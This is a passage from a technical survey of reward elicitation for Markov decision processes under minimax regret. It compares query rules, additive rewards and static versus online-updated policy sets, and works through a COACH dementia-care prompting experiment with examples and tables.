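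The saving was larger on the two-server problem, where 200 questions under the current-solution rule brought regret almost to zero even though 900 rewards were unknown. The questions covered only about 12% of the pairs, at roughly two per pair. The number of questions needed seems to depend less on how many rewards are unknown than on how many of them affect the choice between good policies. Reducing regret almost to zero is a weaker result than the proofs of optimality on the random MDPs, though. Regan notes in the research proposal that resource allocation has no human user, so the problem tests how many questions the method needs but provides little evidence about whether people could answer them.

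Under maximin, the questions covered 68% of the pairs, or 612. Each question concerns only one pair, so the run must have included more than 600 questions. The figure shows how widely maximin spread its questions, but it is not comparable with results from the first 200 questions under minimax regret.

### Why regret finds better guarantees than maximin

Maximin finds the policy with the best guarantee for the current reward set, but in the random MDPs its guarantee soon fell behind. This happened because the guarantee also depends on the reward set, and therefore on the questions asked so far.

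In the running example, maximin picks B, which is worth at least 27. If the system applies the current-solution rule to this policy, only B has a positive weight, since the policy never visits A and maximin has no rival policy. So the system asks "is r(B) at least 4?" The user says yes, and the guarantee rises to 36. The user answers no to the next two questions, at 4.5 and 4.25. The system can keep halving B's interval forever, but the guarantee will never rise above 36 because r(B) is 4. The system will never ask about A, whose lower limit is still 0.

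The regret-guided system asks about A because A might be much better than B. The table compares the lowest possible value of the policy each system would choose after each answer.

| Questions answered | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 36 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 36 | 33.75 |
| 3 | 36 | 45 |

Maximin leads at first and then stalls, as it did in the experiments. The effect would be weaker in a larger problem, where the cautious policy passes through many states and the system learns something about each of them. But the system would still keep asking about the policy it would already choose, even though an option that currently looks risky may offer the best chance of a higher guarantee.

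The largest-gap rule would avoid this problem because the system would ask about A whichever criterion it used for planning. It would do so by spreading questions over every reward, so the user would have to answer many of them when there are hundreds of rewards.

### Rewards made of shared parts

Another way to need fewer questions is to have fewer unknowns. A reward function is *additive* if it is a sum of separate contributions, each depending on one feature of the situation. In the dementia-care model of 2011, which Regan and Boutilier based on a system called COACH, the reward is

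r = r(goal) + r(progress) + r(delay) + r(prompt).

The terms represent finishing the task, reaching the next step, taking a long time over a step, and the intrusiveness of the system's prompt. For instance, calling a caregiver carries the same penalty at every step of hand-washing and after every delay. The model has 3,012 state–action pairs but only 12 unknown parameters.

The regret calculations carry over with little change. Let θₖ be the k-th parameter and Fₖ the discounted expected number of times a policy collects it, which is the sum of the policy's occupancy frequencies over all the pairs where θₖ applies. The policy's value is then

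F₁ · θ₁ + F₂ · θ₂ + … ,

and the current-solution rule can use Fₖ times the width of θₖ's interval. Suppose a policy calls the caregiver in ten different states, with a frequency of 0.3 in each. With separate rewards, there are ten unknowns, each with a weight of 0.3. With a shared penalty, there is one unknown with a weight of 3, and each answer about it narrows the reward in all ten states.

The system may need to know a shared parameter more precisely because almost every policy collects it. With the current-solution rule, Regan and Boutilier needed about five questions per parameter to find the optimal policy in the care model, compared with fewer than two on the random MDPs of 2009. The total was still only about 60 questions for more than 3,000 pairs.

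Shared parameters are harder to ask about, however. A user can judge a whole situation, such as a strong prompt after a long delay at step 3, but nobody experiences the prompt penalty on its own. Decision analysts therefore ask two types of questions. *Local* questions vary one feature and hold the others fixed. For example, a caregiver might be asked to choose, for the same step and delay, between a medium prompt for certain and a gamble between no prompt and a call for help. From the answers, the analyst can place the medium prompt on a scale between the two extremes, but can't tell how much prompts matter relative to delays. That requires a few *global* questions, in which several features change at once. Most of the questions can be local, and these are easier because the user has to think about only one feature.

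*Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) develops heuristics that follow these principles of decision theory when choosing questions about additive rewards. It also presents exact and approximate algorithms for finding robust policies under such rewards, and evaluates the methods on computing-resource allocation and assistive technology.

All this assumes that the features contribute to the reward independently. A caregiver might not mind a strong prompt or a long delay but find the two together distressing. An additive model has no parameter for the combination, so the user's actual rewards would lie outside the reward set and the regret bound would no longer hold. In the research proposal, Regan suggests letting the user define a *concept*, a combination of features that carries its own bonus, and computing minimax regret over both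 the possible rewards and the possible definitions of the concept. The model could then represent the combination, but the system would have to ask about the concept's definition as well as the rewards.

### Valuing a question before asking it

Neither rule calculates what a question is worth. Regan, in the same research proposal, defines the value of a question as the drop in minimax regret that it brings. If the system has probabilities for the answers, this is

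MMR(R) − Σ Pr(answer) · MMR(R after the answer),

with the sum running over the possible answers. Without probabilities, the value is the smaller of the two possible drops. In the running example, "is r(A) at least 4?" has a value of 22.5 − 7.5 = 15, since both answers lead to the same regret.

The second question shows how a midpoint can be a poor choice. When r(A) is in [4, 8], a yes to "at least 6?" reduces the regret from 7.5 to 0, but a no reduces it only to 6.75. "At least 5?" would be better, because a yes would also prove A optimal and a no would reduce the regret to 6. Whatever r(A) is, asking at 5 leaves no more regret than asking at 6, because 5 is B's upper limit, the point where A becomes certain to be the better choice. The midpoint rule does not take that limit into account.

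A system could avoid such mistakes by valuing every candidate question, but that takes a lot of computation. The two-server problem has 900 pairs, so even with one number b for each, there are 1,800 possible answers, and each answer needs its own regret computation. Each computation can take up to three seconds, so the user could wait an hour and a half for the next question. The current-solution rule needs no computation beyond what the system has already done.

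### When one question is not enough

A more basic problem is that a question can be useless on its own but valuable together with another. Suppose one plan gives a known reward of 16. Another gives the sum of two unknown rewards, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, so its expected value is 10. One bound query can raise the expected value of one of these rewards from 5 to at most 10, which brings the plan's total to at most 15. Since no single answer can change the decision, a system that evaluates questions one at a time by expected value would pick the known 16 and ask nothing. But if it asked two questions and the user said that both rewards are at least 8, the second plan's expected value would rise to 18, making it the better choice.

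In *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, Boutilier (2002) identified this failure and proposed treating questioning as a sequential decision problem. The hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. The system can ask a question, which has a cost and may yield a wrong answer, or make a final decision, which ends the process. A question's value then includes the value of what the system might do after the answer, including asking more questions. In the example, both rewards are at least 8 in only 4% of cases, so the two questions are worth asking only if their cost is low. Boutilier's model can account for this because it includes the cost of each question.

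This makes the optimisation problem much harder, because the system has to plan for every state of knowledge it might reach. Boutilier approximates the value of each type of question in advance, so that the system can respond quickly during the session with the user. The method also searches for the best probability for each standard gamble, instead of taking the midpoint.

The current-solution rule would keep asking questions in the example, even though it doesn't look ahead. The second plan could still yield 20, so the policy with the smallest max regret takes it with probability 0.2, and both unknown rewards have a positive weight. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't assess whether the questions are worth the effort, or which combination of them would determine which plan to choose fastest.

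### Searching through sequences of questions

*Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes a newer approach, using Monte Carlo tree search to plan ahead during the session. The user compares pairs of alternatives that differ on several criteria, and the system keeps a probability distribution over the user's possible value functions. It chooses questions to minimize the variance of this distribution after a fixed number of questions.

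The search builds a tree of possible questions, starting from the answers so far. It repeats four steps:

1. Follow a path down the tree, favouring questions that have done well in earlier simulations or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Add a new question at the end of the path.
3. Complete the sequence with random questions, predict the user's answers from the current distribution, and calculate how much the variance falls.
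4. Credit the result to every question on the path.

After 300 repetitions, the system asks the first question with the best average result. Once the user has answered, it starts a new search.

Wang and colleagues tested tree search with simulated users on problems with two to five criteria and six to ten alternatives. They measured the remaining uncertainty after two, four, six and eight questions. They compared tree search with rules that look one or two questions ahead to reduce uncertainty about which alternative of each pair the user prefers, a rule that splits the remaining value functions as evenly as possible, and random questions. The table gives the share of 640 test cases in which tree search left less uncertainty than each other method.

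| Compared with | Lower variance | Less uncertainty about pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One question ahead | 73% | 64% |
| Two questions ahead | 73% | 65% |
| Even split | 74% | 68% |
| Random questions | 92% | 82% |

In most settings, the advantage grew with the number of questions, as expected if planning ahead helps. However, looking two steps ahead instead of one did not clearly help. For the rule based on uncertainty about pairs, one step did better than two in 350 cases and worse in 290. A similar rule based on the alternatives' ranks did slightly better with two steps, but the difference could be due to chance. The tests also lack a rule that reduces variance one question at a time. Some of the gain from tree search may therefore come from its different target and not from looking further ahead.

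Wang and colleagues' method would also need a different target for reward elicitation. It is designed to learn the user's preferences as a whole, whereas the 2009 experiments reached zero regret with two thirds of the reward uncertainty remaining. A tree search could score each simulated sequence by the minimax regret at its end, but this would be slow. Regan and Boutilier limited each regret computation in the care model to one second. At that speed, 300 simulated sequences would take five minutes per question, and the ten seconds they allowed for a user's reply would be enough for about ten sequences.

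## Fixing the candidate policies in advance or updating them between answers

The planner has to recheck every candidate rival after each answer, so a large set of nondominated policies keeps the user waiting. Regan and Boutilier found that on random MDPs with 256 states and six reward dimensions, one minimax regret computation with 500 policies took just under 0.4 seconds on average, and the time grew linearly with the number of policies. At that rate, 6,000 policies, roughly the average for eight reward dimensions, would take about five seconds. In the care model, which has 12 dimensions, less than 5% of the nondominated policies could be used within a one-second limit.

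Most of the missing policies make little difference. With those 500 policies, the computed minimax regret was within 2% of the exact value. Oh and Kim found a similar result on their MDPs with 64 states and four reward dimensions. There, πWitness came within 5% of the exact minimax regret using, on average, only 72 of the nearly 10,700 nondominated policies.

The choice of those 72 policies matters. πWitness was set to work first on the policies that had raised the achievable value most when it added them. Oh and Kim's approximate search follows random straight lines through the reward set and adds every policy it finds. It reached the 5% mark in 26 seconds instead of 243, but with 730 policies. This works well for a single computation but poorly for a session with a user, because the system must go through the extra policies again after every answer.

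These percentages come from comparing the approximate result with the exact one. A system that uses a subset because the exact computation is impractical needs another way to estimate its error.

### Value error and the certificate

Write G for the subset, V(r) for the value of the best policy under rewards r, and V(r, G) for the value of the best policy in G under the same rewards. The *value error* is the largest gap between the two:

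E(G, R) = max over r in R of [V(r) − V(r, G)].

When the planner considers only rivals from G, it computes

MMR(G, R) = min over f in F of max over r in R of [V(r, G) − f · r].

The restriction applies only to the rivals. The planner can still choose any policy f, including one that is not in G.

Let f be the policy that this computation returns. For any reward function in R, its regret splits into two parts:

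V(r) − f · r = [V(r) − V(r, G)] + [V(r, G) − f · r].

The first bracket is never more than E(G, R), and the second is never more than MMR(G, R). Therefore

MR(f, R) ≤ MMR(G, R) + E(G, R).

The right-hand side is the *certified regret*, which the system can compute and report to the user. It may be too high because the two brackets can reach their maximum under different rewards.

The same inequality shows how close f is to the best possible policy. Leaving out rivals can only lower the computed regret, so MMR(G, R) is at most the true minimax regret, MMR(R). It follows that

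MR(f, R) ≤ MMR(R) + E(G, R),

which puts f within one value error of the minimum. Regan and Boutilier state a bound of two value errors in their 2010 paper and repeat it in 2011. They may have counted one error for the computed regret and another for the policy. But the computed regret is never too high, so the first error can't add to the second.

The difference affects the stopping rule. Regan and Boutilier (2011) end the session once MMR(G, R) + E(G, R) is no higher than the target. Their stated bounds would guarantee only that max regret is at most MMR(G, R) plus three value errors, so the rule needs the tighter bound. Their pseudocode leaves out the value error and compares only MMR(G, R) with the target, which would not give the user any guarantee.

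### Finding the policies that matter most

The 2010 version of πWitness can stop early with a subset, but it doesn't provide a bound on the value error, as the *nondominated region vertex* (NRV) algorithm of 2011 does. Like πWitness, NRV adapts a method for MDPs with hidden states, in this case one that Hsien-Te Cheng developed in 1988.

The policies in G divide the reward set into regions with flat borders, one for each policy that is the best in G for some reward. Within a region, V(r, G) is the value of that region's policy, so the error is that policy's loss against the optimal policy for r. As in the max regret calculation, this loss is a convex function of r, so it is largest at a corner (vertex) of the region. The largest error over the whole reward set is therefore at one of the regions' finitely many vertices.

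NRV works as follows:

1. Pick a corner of the reward set, solve the MDP for those rewards, and put the optimal policy in G.
2. List the corners of the new policy's region.
3. Solve the MDP at each new corner, and update the error at every corner found so far.
4. Add the policy that is optimal at the corner with the largest error, and go back to step 2. Stop when no corner has an error above a chosen threshold.

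Step 2 only needs to list the corners of the new policy's region. The new policy takes over parts of the old regions, so every new corner lies on the border of its region. When the algorithm stops, the value error is at most the threshold. If the system has to stop it earlier, the value error of the current set is the largest error in the list.

To see this in the running example, add an action D with a known reward of 4.5 per step, so that choosing D is always worth 9 × 4.5 = 40.5. The other intervals are still r(A) in [0, 8], r(B) in [3, 5] and r(C) in [0, 2]. C is still never the best choice, so r(A) and r(B) are the only unknown rewards that matter.

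Suppose NRV starts at r(A) = 8 and r(B) = 3, where A is optimal. A is then the only policy in the set, so its region is the whole reward set. The error is largest at r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 5, where B is worth 45 and A is worth 0, so NRV adds B. B's region consists of the rewards with r(B) ≥ r(A). At two of its corners, one with r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 3 and the other with r(A) = r(B) = 3, D is worth 40.5 and B only 27, so the error is 13.5. NRV adds D next, and the error falls to zero everywhere. A system limited to two policies would have stopped at {A, B}, with a value error of 13.5.

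Regan and Boutilier tested NRV on random MDPs with 128 states. The value error fell to well under 1% of its initial level after 500 policies, and nearly to 0.1% after 2,000. The initial error, with no policies in the set, is presumably the highest value that any policy could earn. In the example, this would be 72, and A and B alone would bring the error down to 19% of it. Because the initial error is so high, even 1% of it could be a noticeable loss in a session meant to bring regret close to zero.

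NRV also found the complete nondominated set faster than πWitness on small problems, but the gap narrowed as the number of reward dimensions rose from six to eight. This is likely because the reward set has more corners in higher dimensions. A set made of intervals has 64 corners in six dimensions and 256 in eight, even before any policy divides it.

Some of this difficulty seems unavoidable. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) studies a planner that must reserve a small menu of first actions before learning the reward weights. For example, a delivery hub might have to book loading bays before it knows how a customer values speed against fuel. Yang defines a menu's loss in the same way as value error, as the largest gap in value, over all weights, between the best plan and the best plan that starts with a reserved action. Deciding whether this loss stays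 within a given tolerance is coNP-complete if the number of reward features can grow, but takes polynomial time for any fixed number of features.

The corner result is also useful when a system has to learn its policies by trial and error. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) uses it for problems with several objectives and unknown weights. Step 3 of NRV would be far too slow there, because finding the optimal policy at each corner could take a long training run. The algorithm instead combines the policies it already has, taking in each state the action with the highest value under any of them. The combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the set, so its advantage at a corner is an improvement the system can certainly achieve. The algorithm trains next at the corner where this advantage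 is largest. The advantage may be smaller than the actual error, so it helps to choose the next policy but could not replace the value error in a certificate.

### Updating the set during the session

Before the session, the system needs an initial reward set, a target for regret, and a subset of policies small enough for quick computation. Regan and Boutilier then repeat these steps:

1. Compute minimax regret for the current reward set, with rivals from the current subset. Stop if the certified regret has reached the target.
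2. Use the resulting policy and its worst rival to choose a question, and ask it.
3. Shrink the reward set according to the answer.
4. Prune the policies that have become dominated.
5. Run NRV for as long as time allows to add new policies.

A static set goes through only the first three steps. Its value error can still fall because the maximum is now over a smaller reward set, but the system has to recompute the error to benefit.

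In step 4, the system tests each policy f in the subset with a linear program:

maximise δ over δ and r in R, subject to δ ≤ f · r − h · r for every other policy h in the subset.

The result is the largest margin by which f can beat all the others at once. If it is negative, then under every remaining reward function some other policy in the subset is better than f. Removing f therefore leaves V(r, G) unchanged throughout R, so neither the computed regret nor the value error changes. The removal only reduces the number of policies to check, which makes room for new ones.

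The system can skip many of these programs because NRV stores the rewards at which it found each policy to be optimal. If the latest answer has not ruled out those rewards, the policy is still nondominated, so the system only needs to test the other policies.

The system does steps 4 and 5 while the user is thinking about the next question, so the set it prepares is one answer behind. This is safe because the reward set only shrinks, so a policy that was dominated before the answer is still dominated after it, and the old value error is still an upper limit on the new one. The updates can also run in the background over several questions. A system could also compute every nondominated policy before the session and draw its additions from that list, but this is practical only when the full set is small enough to compute.

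Adding a rival policy can raise the computed regret. If it doesn't also reduce the largest error, the certified regret for the newly computed policy may go up. NRV makes this less likely by always adding a policy at the corner with the largest error, but it can still happen when several corners share that error.

### A static set that stops making progress

If a user in the four-action example has actual rewards of 4 for A and 3.5 for B, the best choice is D, whose reward is known to be 4.5. The table compares a static set {A, B} with a set to which the system has added D. In both cases, the system could ask the table's questions under the current-solution rule, with the rival included and ties broken suitably.

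| Latest answer | r(A) | r(B) | Computed regret, static | Value error, static | Certified regret, static | Certified regret with D added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | [0, 8] | [3, 5] | 19.7 | 13.5 | 33.2 | 19.7 |
| A is at least 4 | [4, 8] | [3, 5] | 7.5 | 4.5 | 12 | 7.5 |
| A is below 6 | [4, 6] | [3, 5] | 6.75 | 4.5 | 11.25 | 6.75 |
| A is below 5 | [4, 5] | [3, 5] | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 |
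| B is below 4 | [4, 5] | [3, 4] | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| A is below 4.5 | [4, 4.5] | [3, 4] | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |

The starting regret is 19.7, down from 22.5, because the planner can now mix A with D, which is safer than mixing A with B. It can do this even with the static set, which limits only the rival policies.

The first answer cuts the value error from 13.5 to 4.5. The error is now largest at r(A) = 4, where A is worth 36 and D is worth 40.5. Later answers lower A's upper limit, but truthful answers can't rule out r(A) = 4 because it is the actual reward. B doesn't reduce the error either, since its reward is lower still. The value error stays at 4.5 as long as D is missing from the candidate policies.

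In the first four rows, allowing for the value error is unnecessary. The static planner's policy could lose no more to D than to A or B, so its actual max regret equals the computed figure. The value error matters in the fifth row, where no rival in the static set can beat A any more. The planner picks A and computes a regret of zero, although A could lose 4.5 to D. A system that followed the pseudocode and ignored the value error would stop here and recommend A as optimal. With D in the set, the planner mixes A and D equally and correctly computes a regret of 2.25.

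After one more answer, the system that has added D can prove it optimal. The static system can keep asking whether A is at least 4.25, then 4.125, and so on, but its certified regret will stay at 4.5 if the planner treats zero as the lowest possible regret, which is natural for a loss. If the planner allowed negative values, D would have a computed regret of −2.25 against A and B after the next answer, which would offset half of the value error. The bound would then shrink towards zero, but only over an endless series of ever finer questions.

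The increase in the set's size from adding D can be temporary. After the user says that B is below 4, the pruning program for B gives −4.5, because B is always worth at least 4.5 less than D. The system can then drop B, which leaves two policies again.

Not every user would run into this problem. If r(A) were 7, the answer to "is A at least 6?" would make A better than both B and D, and the static set's value error would drop to zero. The value error stays above zero when the set contains no policy that is best for the user. To rule this out for every possible user, the set must have no value error from the start. In Yang's setting, a menu achieves that only if the plans it leaves open include every corner of the range of possible outcomes, because each corner is the unique best outcome for some weights. Similarly, a set of policies without value error must contain each policy that is the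 only best one under some rewards in R, or one with the same value throughout R. It can leave out policies that only ever tie for best.

### When a fixed set makes sense

To update the set between answers, the system must be able to compute a new policy within seconds. This is realistic for a model with a few thousand state–action pairs, but not when every new policy requires training a language model.

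*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called PALM for that case. PALM prepares a small portfolio of language models for users who weigh qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness differently. It aims to include, for any weighting, a model that does almost as well as one trained for that weighting. The portfolio's value error is the largest additive shortfall across weightings, measured against what the training procedure can achieve.

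PALM starts with a grid of weightings and trains a model for each one unless it can prove that an existing model is good enough. It can often prove this without training because the best achievable value is convex in the weights. For a weighting halfway between two others, that value can't exceed the average of the two best values. If a model in the portfolio already comes close to that limit, no new model is needed. NRV, by contrast, solves an MDP at every new corner to find the exact error. In a task with four reward dimensions and a grid of 14,911 weightings, PALM trained 11 or 12 models and kept five after discarding the redundant ones. Small portfolios also did well in the KAPS experiments by Lutz and colleagues, where the largest drop in regret came from preparing two policies instead of one.

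Both methods leave the choice from the portfolio until the uncertainty is resolved, so the user only needs a guarantee that the value error is small. Reward elicitation must also account for the regret from rewards that are still unknown.

A fixed set can also save work when many people use the same system, because the nondominated policies depend on the environment and the initial reward set, not on any one user. In *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy approximate the set once and then search it separately for each user. On MDPs with 128 states and three reward dimensions, preparing an average of 154 policies took about 52 minutes, and they used the same set for 50 simulated users.

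They intended every possible policy to have a vector of values within 0.1 of that of some policy in the set. If the set had achieved this, the loss with four reward dimensions could not have exceeded 0.2, but the average loss in their tests was 0.519. The set may not account for all of this loss, because interactive value iteration, which doesn't use a prepared set, averaged 0.493 on the same problems. However, the algorithm uses 0.1 only as a threshold for deciding whether to add another policy, and doesn't check afterwards how much value the finished set could lose.

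## How many questions each strategy needed: the care-assistance experiment

Regan and Boutilier measured how much updating the policy set helped, using a model of COACH, a system that guides people with dementia through everyday tasks such as hand-washing.

### The prompting system and its rewards

COACH uses a camera to track a person's hands at the sink, estimates which step of handwashing they have reached, and plays a recorded prompt if they seem stuck. *The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a test with six residents of a care facility in Toronto. With COACH running, participants with moderate dementia completed 11% more steps without a caregiver's help on average, and needed 60% fewer interactions with the caregiver.

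The system has to weigh the intrusion of a prompt against the chance that it helps, and decide when to call a caregiver. Boger, Hoey and colleagues (2006) set these trade-offs by hand for an earlier version in *A Planning System Based on Markov Decision Processes to Guide People with Dementia*. Finishing the task added 300 to the reward, each new step added 3, and prompts subtracted 3, 5 or 7 depending on how specific they were. The team adjusted the numbers until the system behaved well in simulated trials. They set the penalty for calling the caregiver at 1,000 so that the system would never do it, because they wanted to compare the system's guidance with a human's.

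They note that in real use, the penalty for a call should be smaller than the 300 reward for finishing, since the caregiver is assumed to get the task done. The size of the penalty greatly affects when to call. Ignoring prompts and discounting, a penalty of 200 leaves a net reward of 100, so calling is worthwhile once the person's chance of finishing alone drops below one in three. With a penalty of 280, it is worthwhile only below one in fifteen. Caregivers could reasonably disagree about the right penalty, so the rewards have to be based on their preferences.

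Regan and Boutilier's variant is much smaller than the 2006 model, which had over 22 million states. The task has 14 steps. A state records how many steps are complete, how long the current step has taken (from 0 to "5 or more"), and the strength of any prompt that has failed at this step. The seven actions are waiting, giving a prompt at one of five strengths, and calling the caregiver. The person either moves on to the next step, which resets the delay and the failed prompt to zero, or stalls. Stronger prompts are more likely to work, but the chance of progress falls as the delay grows or after a prompt has failed.

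Multiplying these ranges gives 630 states and 4,410 state–action pairs, but Regan and Boutilier report 3,012. They may have left out combinations that cannot occur, such as a failed prompt with no delay.

The reward is the four-part sum given earlier, with a large bonus for finishing and small values for progress and delay. Regan and Boutilier count 12 unknown parameters but don't list them. They could be one for progress, five for the different delays and six for the prompts and the call, if the bonus for finishing is fixed to set the scale.

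### The two arms

Regan and Boutilier used a simulated user instead of a real caregiver. For their random MDPs, they drew each actual reward at random and placed an interval of random width around it. They set up the care model similarly. The simulated user answered according to the actual rewards, so every answer was correct.

Both arms chose their questions with the current-solution rule and started with the same policies, which the NRV algorithm found. Regan and Boutilier kept this set small enough to compute minimax regret within a second, so it held less than 5% of the nondominated policies. At the speed of their 2010 tests, one second would be enough for about 1,250 policies, so the full nondominated set may have contained more than 25,000.

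The static arm then kept these policies, while the online arm could use the ten seconds allowed for each answer to update them.

### The results

The table shows how many questions each strategy needed, on average, to reduce certified regret, measured as a share of its level before the first question.

| Certified regret | Static set | Online-adjusted set |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the starting level | almost 35 questions | about 12 questions |
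| Zero | not reached; stalled near 18% after about 40 | about 60 questions |

If each question takes one second of computing and ten seconds of thinking, 12 questions take just over two minutes and 60 take 11 minutes. There are 12 parameters, so 12 questions is only one per parameter and 60 is five.

The online arm reached the 20% target with about a third as many questions as the static arm, but this ratio depends heavily on the target. The static arm stalled just below 20%, so it would never have reached a target of 15%. With a looser target, the two arms might have been much closer.

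The static arm used 35 questions, almost three per parameter. Asking three midpoint questions about every parameter would have cut each interval to an eighth of its width. Regan and Boutilier give no results for the largest-gap rule on this model, so it is unclear whether the static arm did better than a system that narrowed every interval in turn.

### Better questions or a tighter certificate

Updating the policies reduces the value error, so the system can prove a lower regret from the same answers. It also changes the policy and the worst rival that the current-solution rule uses to pick the next question, so the answers may be more useful. Each arm used its own set of policies both to bound regret and to pick questions, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

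In the four-action example of the previous section, both sets could lead to the same questions, so the difference came entirely from the certificate.

In a slightly different version of the example, the questions are at fault instead. Suppose r(D) is no longer known to be 4.5 but only to lie in [0, 6]. The static set is again {A, B}, and the user's actual reward for A is 5.2. Questions at 4, 6 and 5 narrow r(A) to [5, 6], and the planner picks A with a computed regret of zero. D could still be worth 9 × (6 − 5) = 9 more than A, so the certified regret is 9. But neither the planner's policy nor any rival in the set takes D, so D has a weight of zero and the system never asks about it. More questions about A can only lower the certified regret towards 9 × (6 − 5.2) = 7.2.

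With D in the set, the system would soon ask "is r(D) at least 3?" If the user said no, D could no longer beat A, so A would be proven optimal. The system could also have proved this with the static set if it had asked the same question.

Regan and Boutilier could have separated the effects by running both arms with the largest-gap rule. That rule ignores the policies, so both arms would have used the same questions, and any difference in certified regret would have come from the certificate. They could also have kept the static arm's questions and answers and recomputed the certificate afterwards with the updated policies.

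### What the stall shows about the policy

Regan and Boutilier conclude that without online adjustment it is "impossible to find the optimal policy". Their plot supports a weaker claim, because it shows upper bounds on max regret. With static queries, the planner could not prove that its policy was optimal, but the policy may still have been good. In the example just given, if r(D) is actually 2, the planner's policy is already optimal and its true regret is zero, yet its certified regret never falls below 7.2. Regan and Boutilier reported true regret as well as max regret in their 2009 experiments, but their 2011 results for the care model do not include true regret.

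The meaning of the 18% also depends on whether the researchers recomputed the static arm's value error after each answer, which the paper doesn't specify. The stopping rule uses the current reward set, which suggests that they did. But when the paper describes the two arms, it calls only the online set's error "decreasing", which suggests that the static arm's error stayed at its original value.

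A fixed value error would explain the stall. The starting bound would be about 82% computed regret and 18% value error. The static arm's computed regret would have fallen to about 2% of the starting bound after 35 questions and to zero after about 40, leaving only the original error. Recomputing that error over the smaller reward set could have lowered the static arm's bound without more questions, and the arm had ten idle seconds per question to do it. The gap between 12 and 35 questions would then partly reflect an outdated error figure.

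If they did recompute the error, the stall is harder to explain. Their minimax regret program, as printed, allows negative values, so the certified regret should approach zero as the intervals shrink. A lasting stall would mean either that the questions had stopped narrowing the rewards that mattered, as in the example with D, or that the software set zero as the lowest possible regret. The 18% could also hide large differences between users, for instance if half the runs reached zero and the other half stopped at 36%.

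A fixed error seems the more likely explanation, since it would produce a flat line in every run. Either way, the comparison probably gives an upper estimate of how much updating the policies helps.

The stall does not necessarily contradict Regan and Boutilier's 2010 conclusion that a small subset of policies gives "very tight approximations to minimax regret". The earlier result compared the approximate regret with the exact regret, whereas the 2011 certificate has to allow for the largest error anywhere in the reward set. An error that is small compared with the initial regret can also become most of what remains once the questions have reduced the rest.

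### A larger static set or a faster computer

The static arm did nothing during the ten seconds between answers, but it could have used that time without changing its policies. A bound query has only two possible answers, so the system could compute minimax regret for both in advance, spending five seconds on each. Since computing time grows roughly linearly with the number of policies, the static set could be about five times as large, containing up to a quarter of the nondominated policies, and the user would not have to wait for the next question.

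A larger static set might have removed most of the stall. In the NRV tests on random MDPs, increasing the set from 500 to 2,000 policies cut the value error by roughly 90%. If the care model behaved similarly, and if the 18% was the original value error, a static set four times as large would have stalled at about 2%. But the care model has more reward dimensions than those MDPs, so its value error probably falls more slowly.

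On a computer more than 20 times as fast, the planner could check every nondominated policy within a second. The static set would then have no value error, and the online arm would have nothing to add. Someone would still have to compute the full set beforehand, but Oh and Kim's algorithm can do this in time proportional to the number of policies.

The search for the worst rival can also be made faster. If each question concerns a single parameter, the reward set consists of 12 separate intervals, so evaluating each rival takes 12 multiplications and no linear program. For 25,000 rivals, that is 300,000 multiplications, which take a current laptop a small fraction of a second. If the questions concern whole state–action pairs, each answer bounds a sum of parameters, so the planner does need linear programs, but with only 12 unknowns. Updating the policies may therefore no longer be necessary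 for a model of this size.

It could still be necessary for a model with more unknown rewards. In the 2010 tests, going from six reward dimensions to eight increased the average number of nondominated policies eightfold. At that rate, a computer 20 times as fast can handle only about three more dimensions.

### How far the numbers carry over

The experiment covers one model and one rule for choosing questions. Regan and Boutilier describe the question counts as averages but do not report the number of runs or how much the counts varied from run to run.

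The simulated user is probably the most optimistic assumption. Five midpoint questions about one parameter narrow it to about 3% of its original interval, so the last ones require very fine judgements. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, Boger, Poupart and colleagues found that caregivers often had trouble putting numbers on the cost of a prompt or the value of finishing only part of a task. But they could often "recognize a good policy when they see it", so the team planned to have them criticise the system's policies and adjust the rewards accordingly.

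The wording of a question can also change the answer. Boutilier describes an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described by the number of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a gamble with the same expected result, but when they were described by the number of deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. A bound query about hand-washing could likewise mention either the chance that the person finishes alone or the chance that they need help.

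Real caregivers might also need more than ten seconds to compare such gambles, which would lengthen the session but give the online arm more time to update its policies.

The 60 questions are an average for this model, not a limit guaranteed by the method. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that minimax regret bounds the loss after the answers are in, but does not bound in advance how many questions are needed to reach a target. A regret bound for one set of possible policies does not generally carry over to another.

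This matters in dementia care because a person's response to prompts changes as the illness progresses. In the running example, the system proves A optimal once r(A) is in [5, 6] and r(B) is in [3, 5]. If A later leads to its state only 90% of the time, and otherwise to a state with no reward, A may be worth as little as 40.5 and B as much as 45. The caregiver's earlier answers are still valid, but A could now be worth 4.5 less than B, so the system may need to ask more questions.

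The comparison between static and online-adjusted sets on COACH appears to have no published replication. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (2012) used COACH in hand-washing trials with a person impersonating a patient, but those trials tested a way of building the prompting model, not a way of asking about rewards.

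## Writing all the questions in advance or choosing each after the last answer

The COACH experiment did not test a list of questions written in advance. For bound queries, simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much longer such a list has to be than a series in which each question is chosen after the last answer.

### Why a fixed list needs every boundary

If the interval for one reward is divided into 2ᵏ cells of equal width, a system that chooses each question after the last answer can find the cell containing the user's actual reward in k questions. Each question halves the interval that remains.

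A fixed list must include all 2ᵏ − 1 boundaries between the cells. If one is missing, rewards just below and just above it lead to the same answers to every question, so the system cannot tell those two cells apart.

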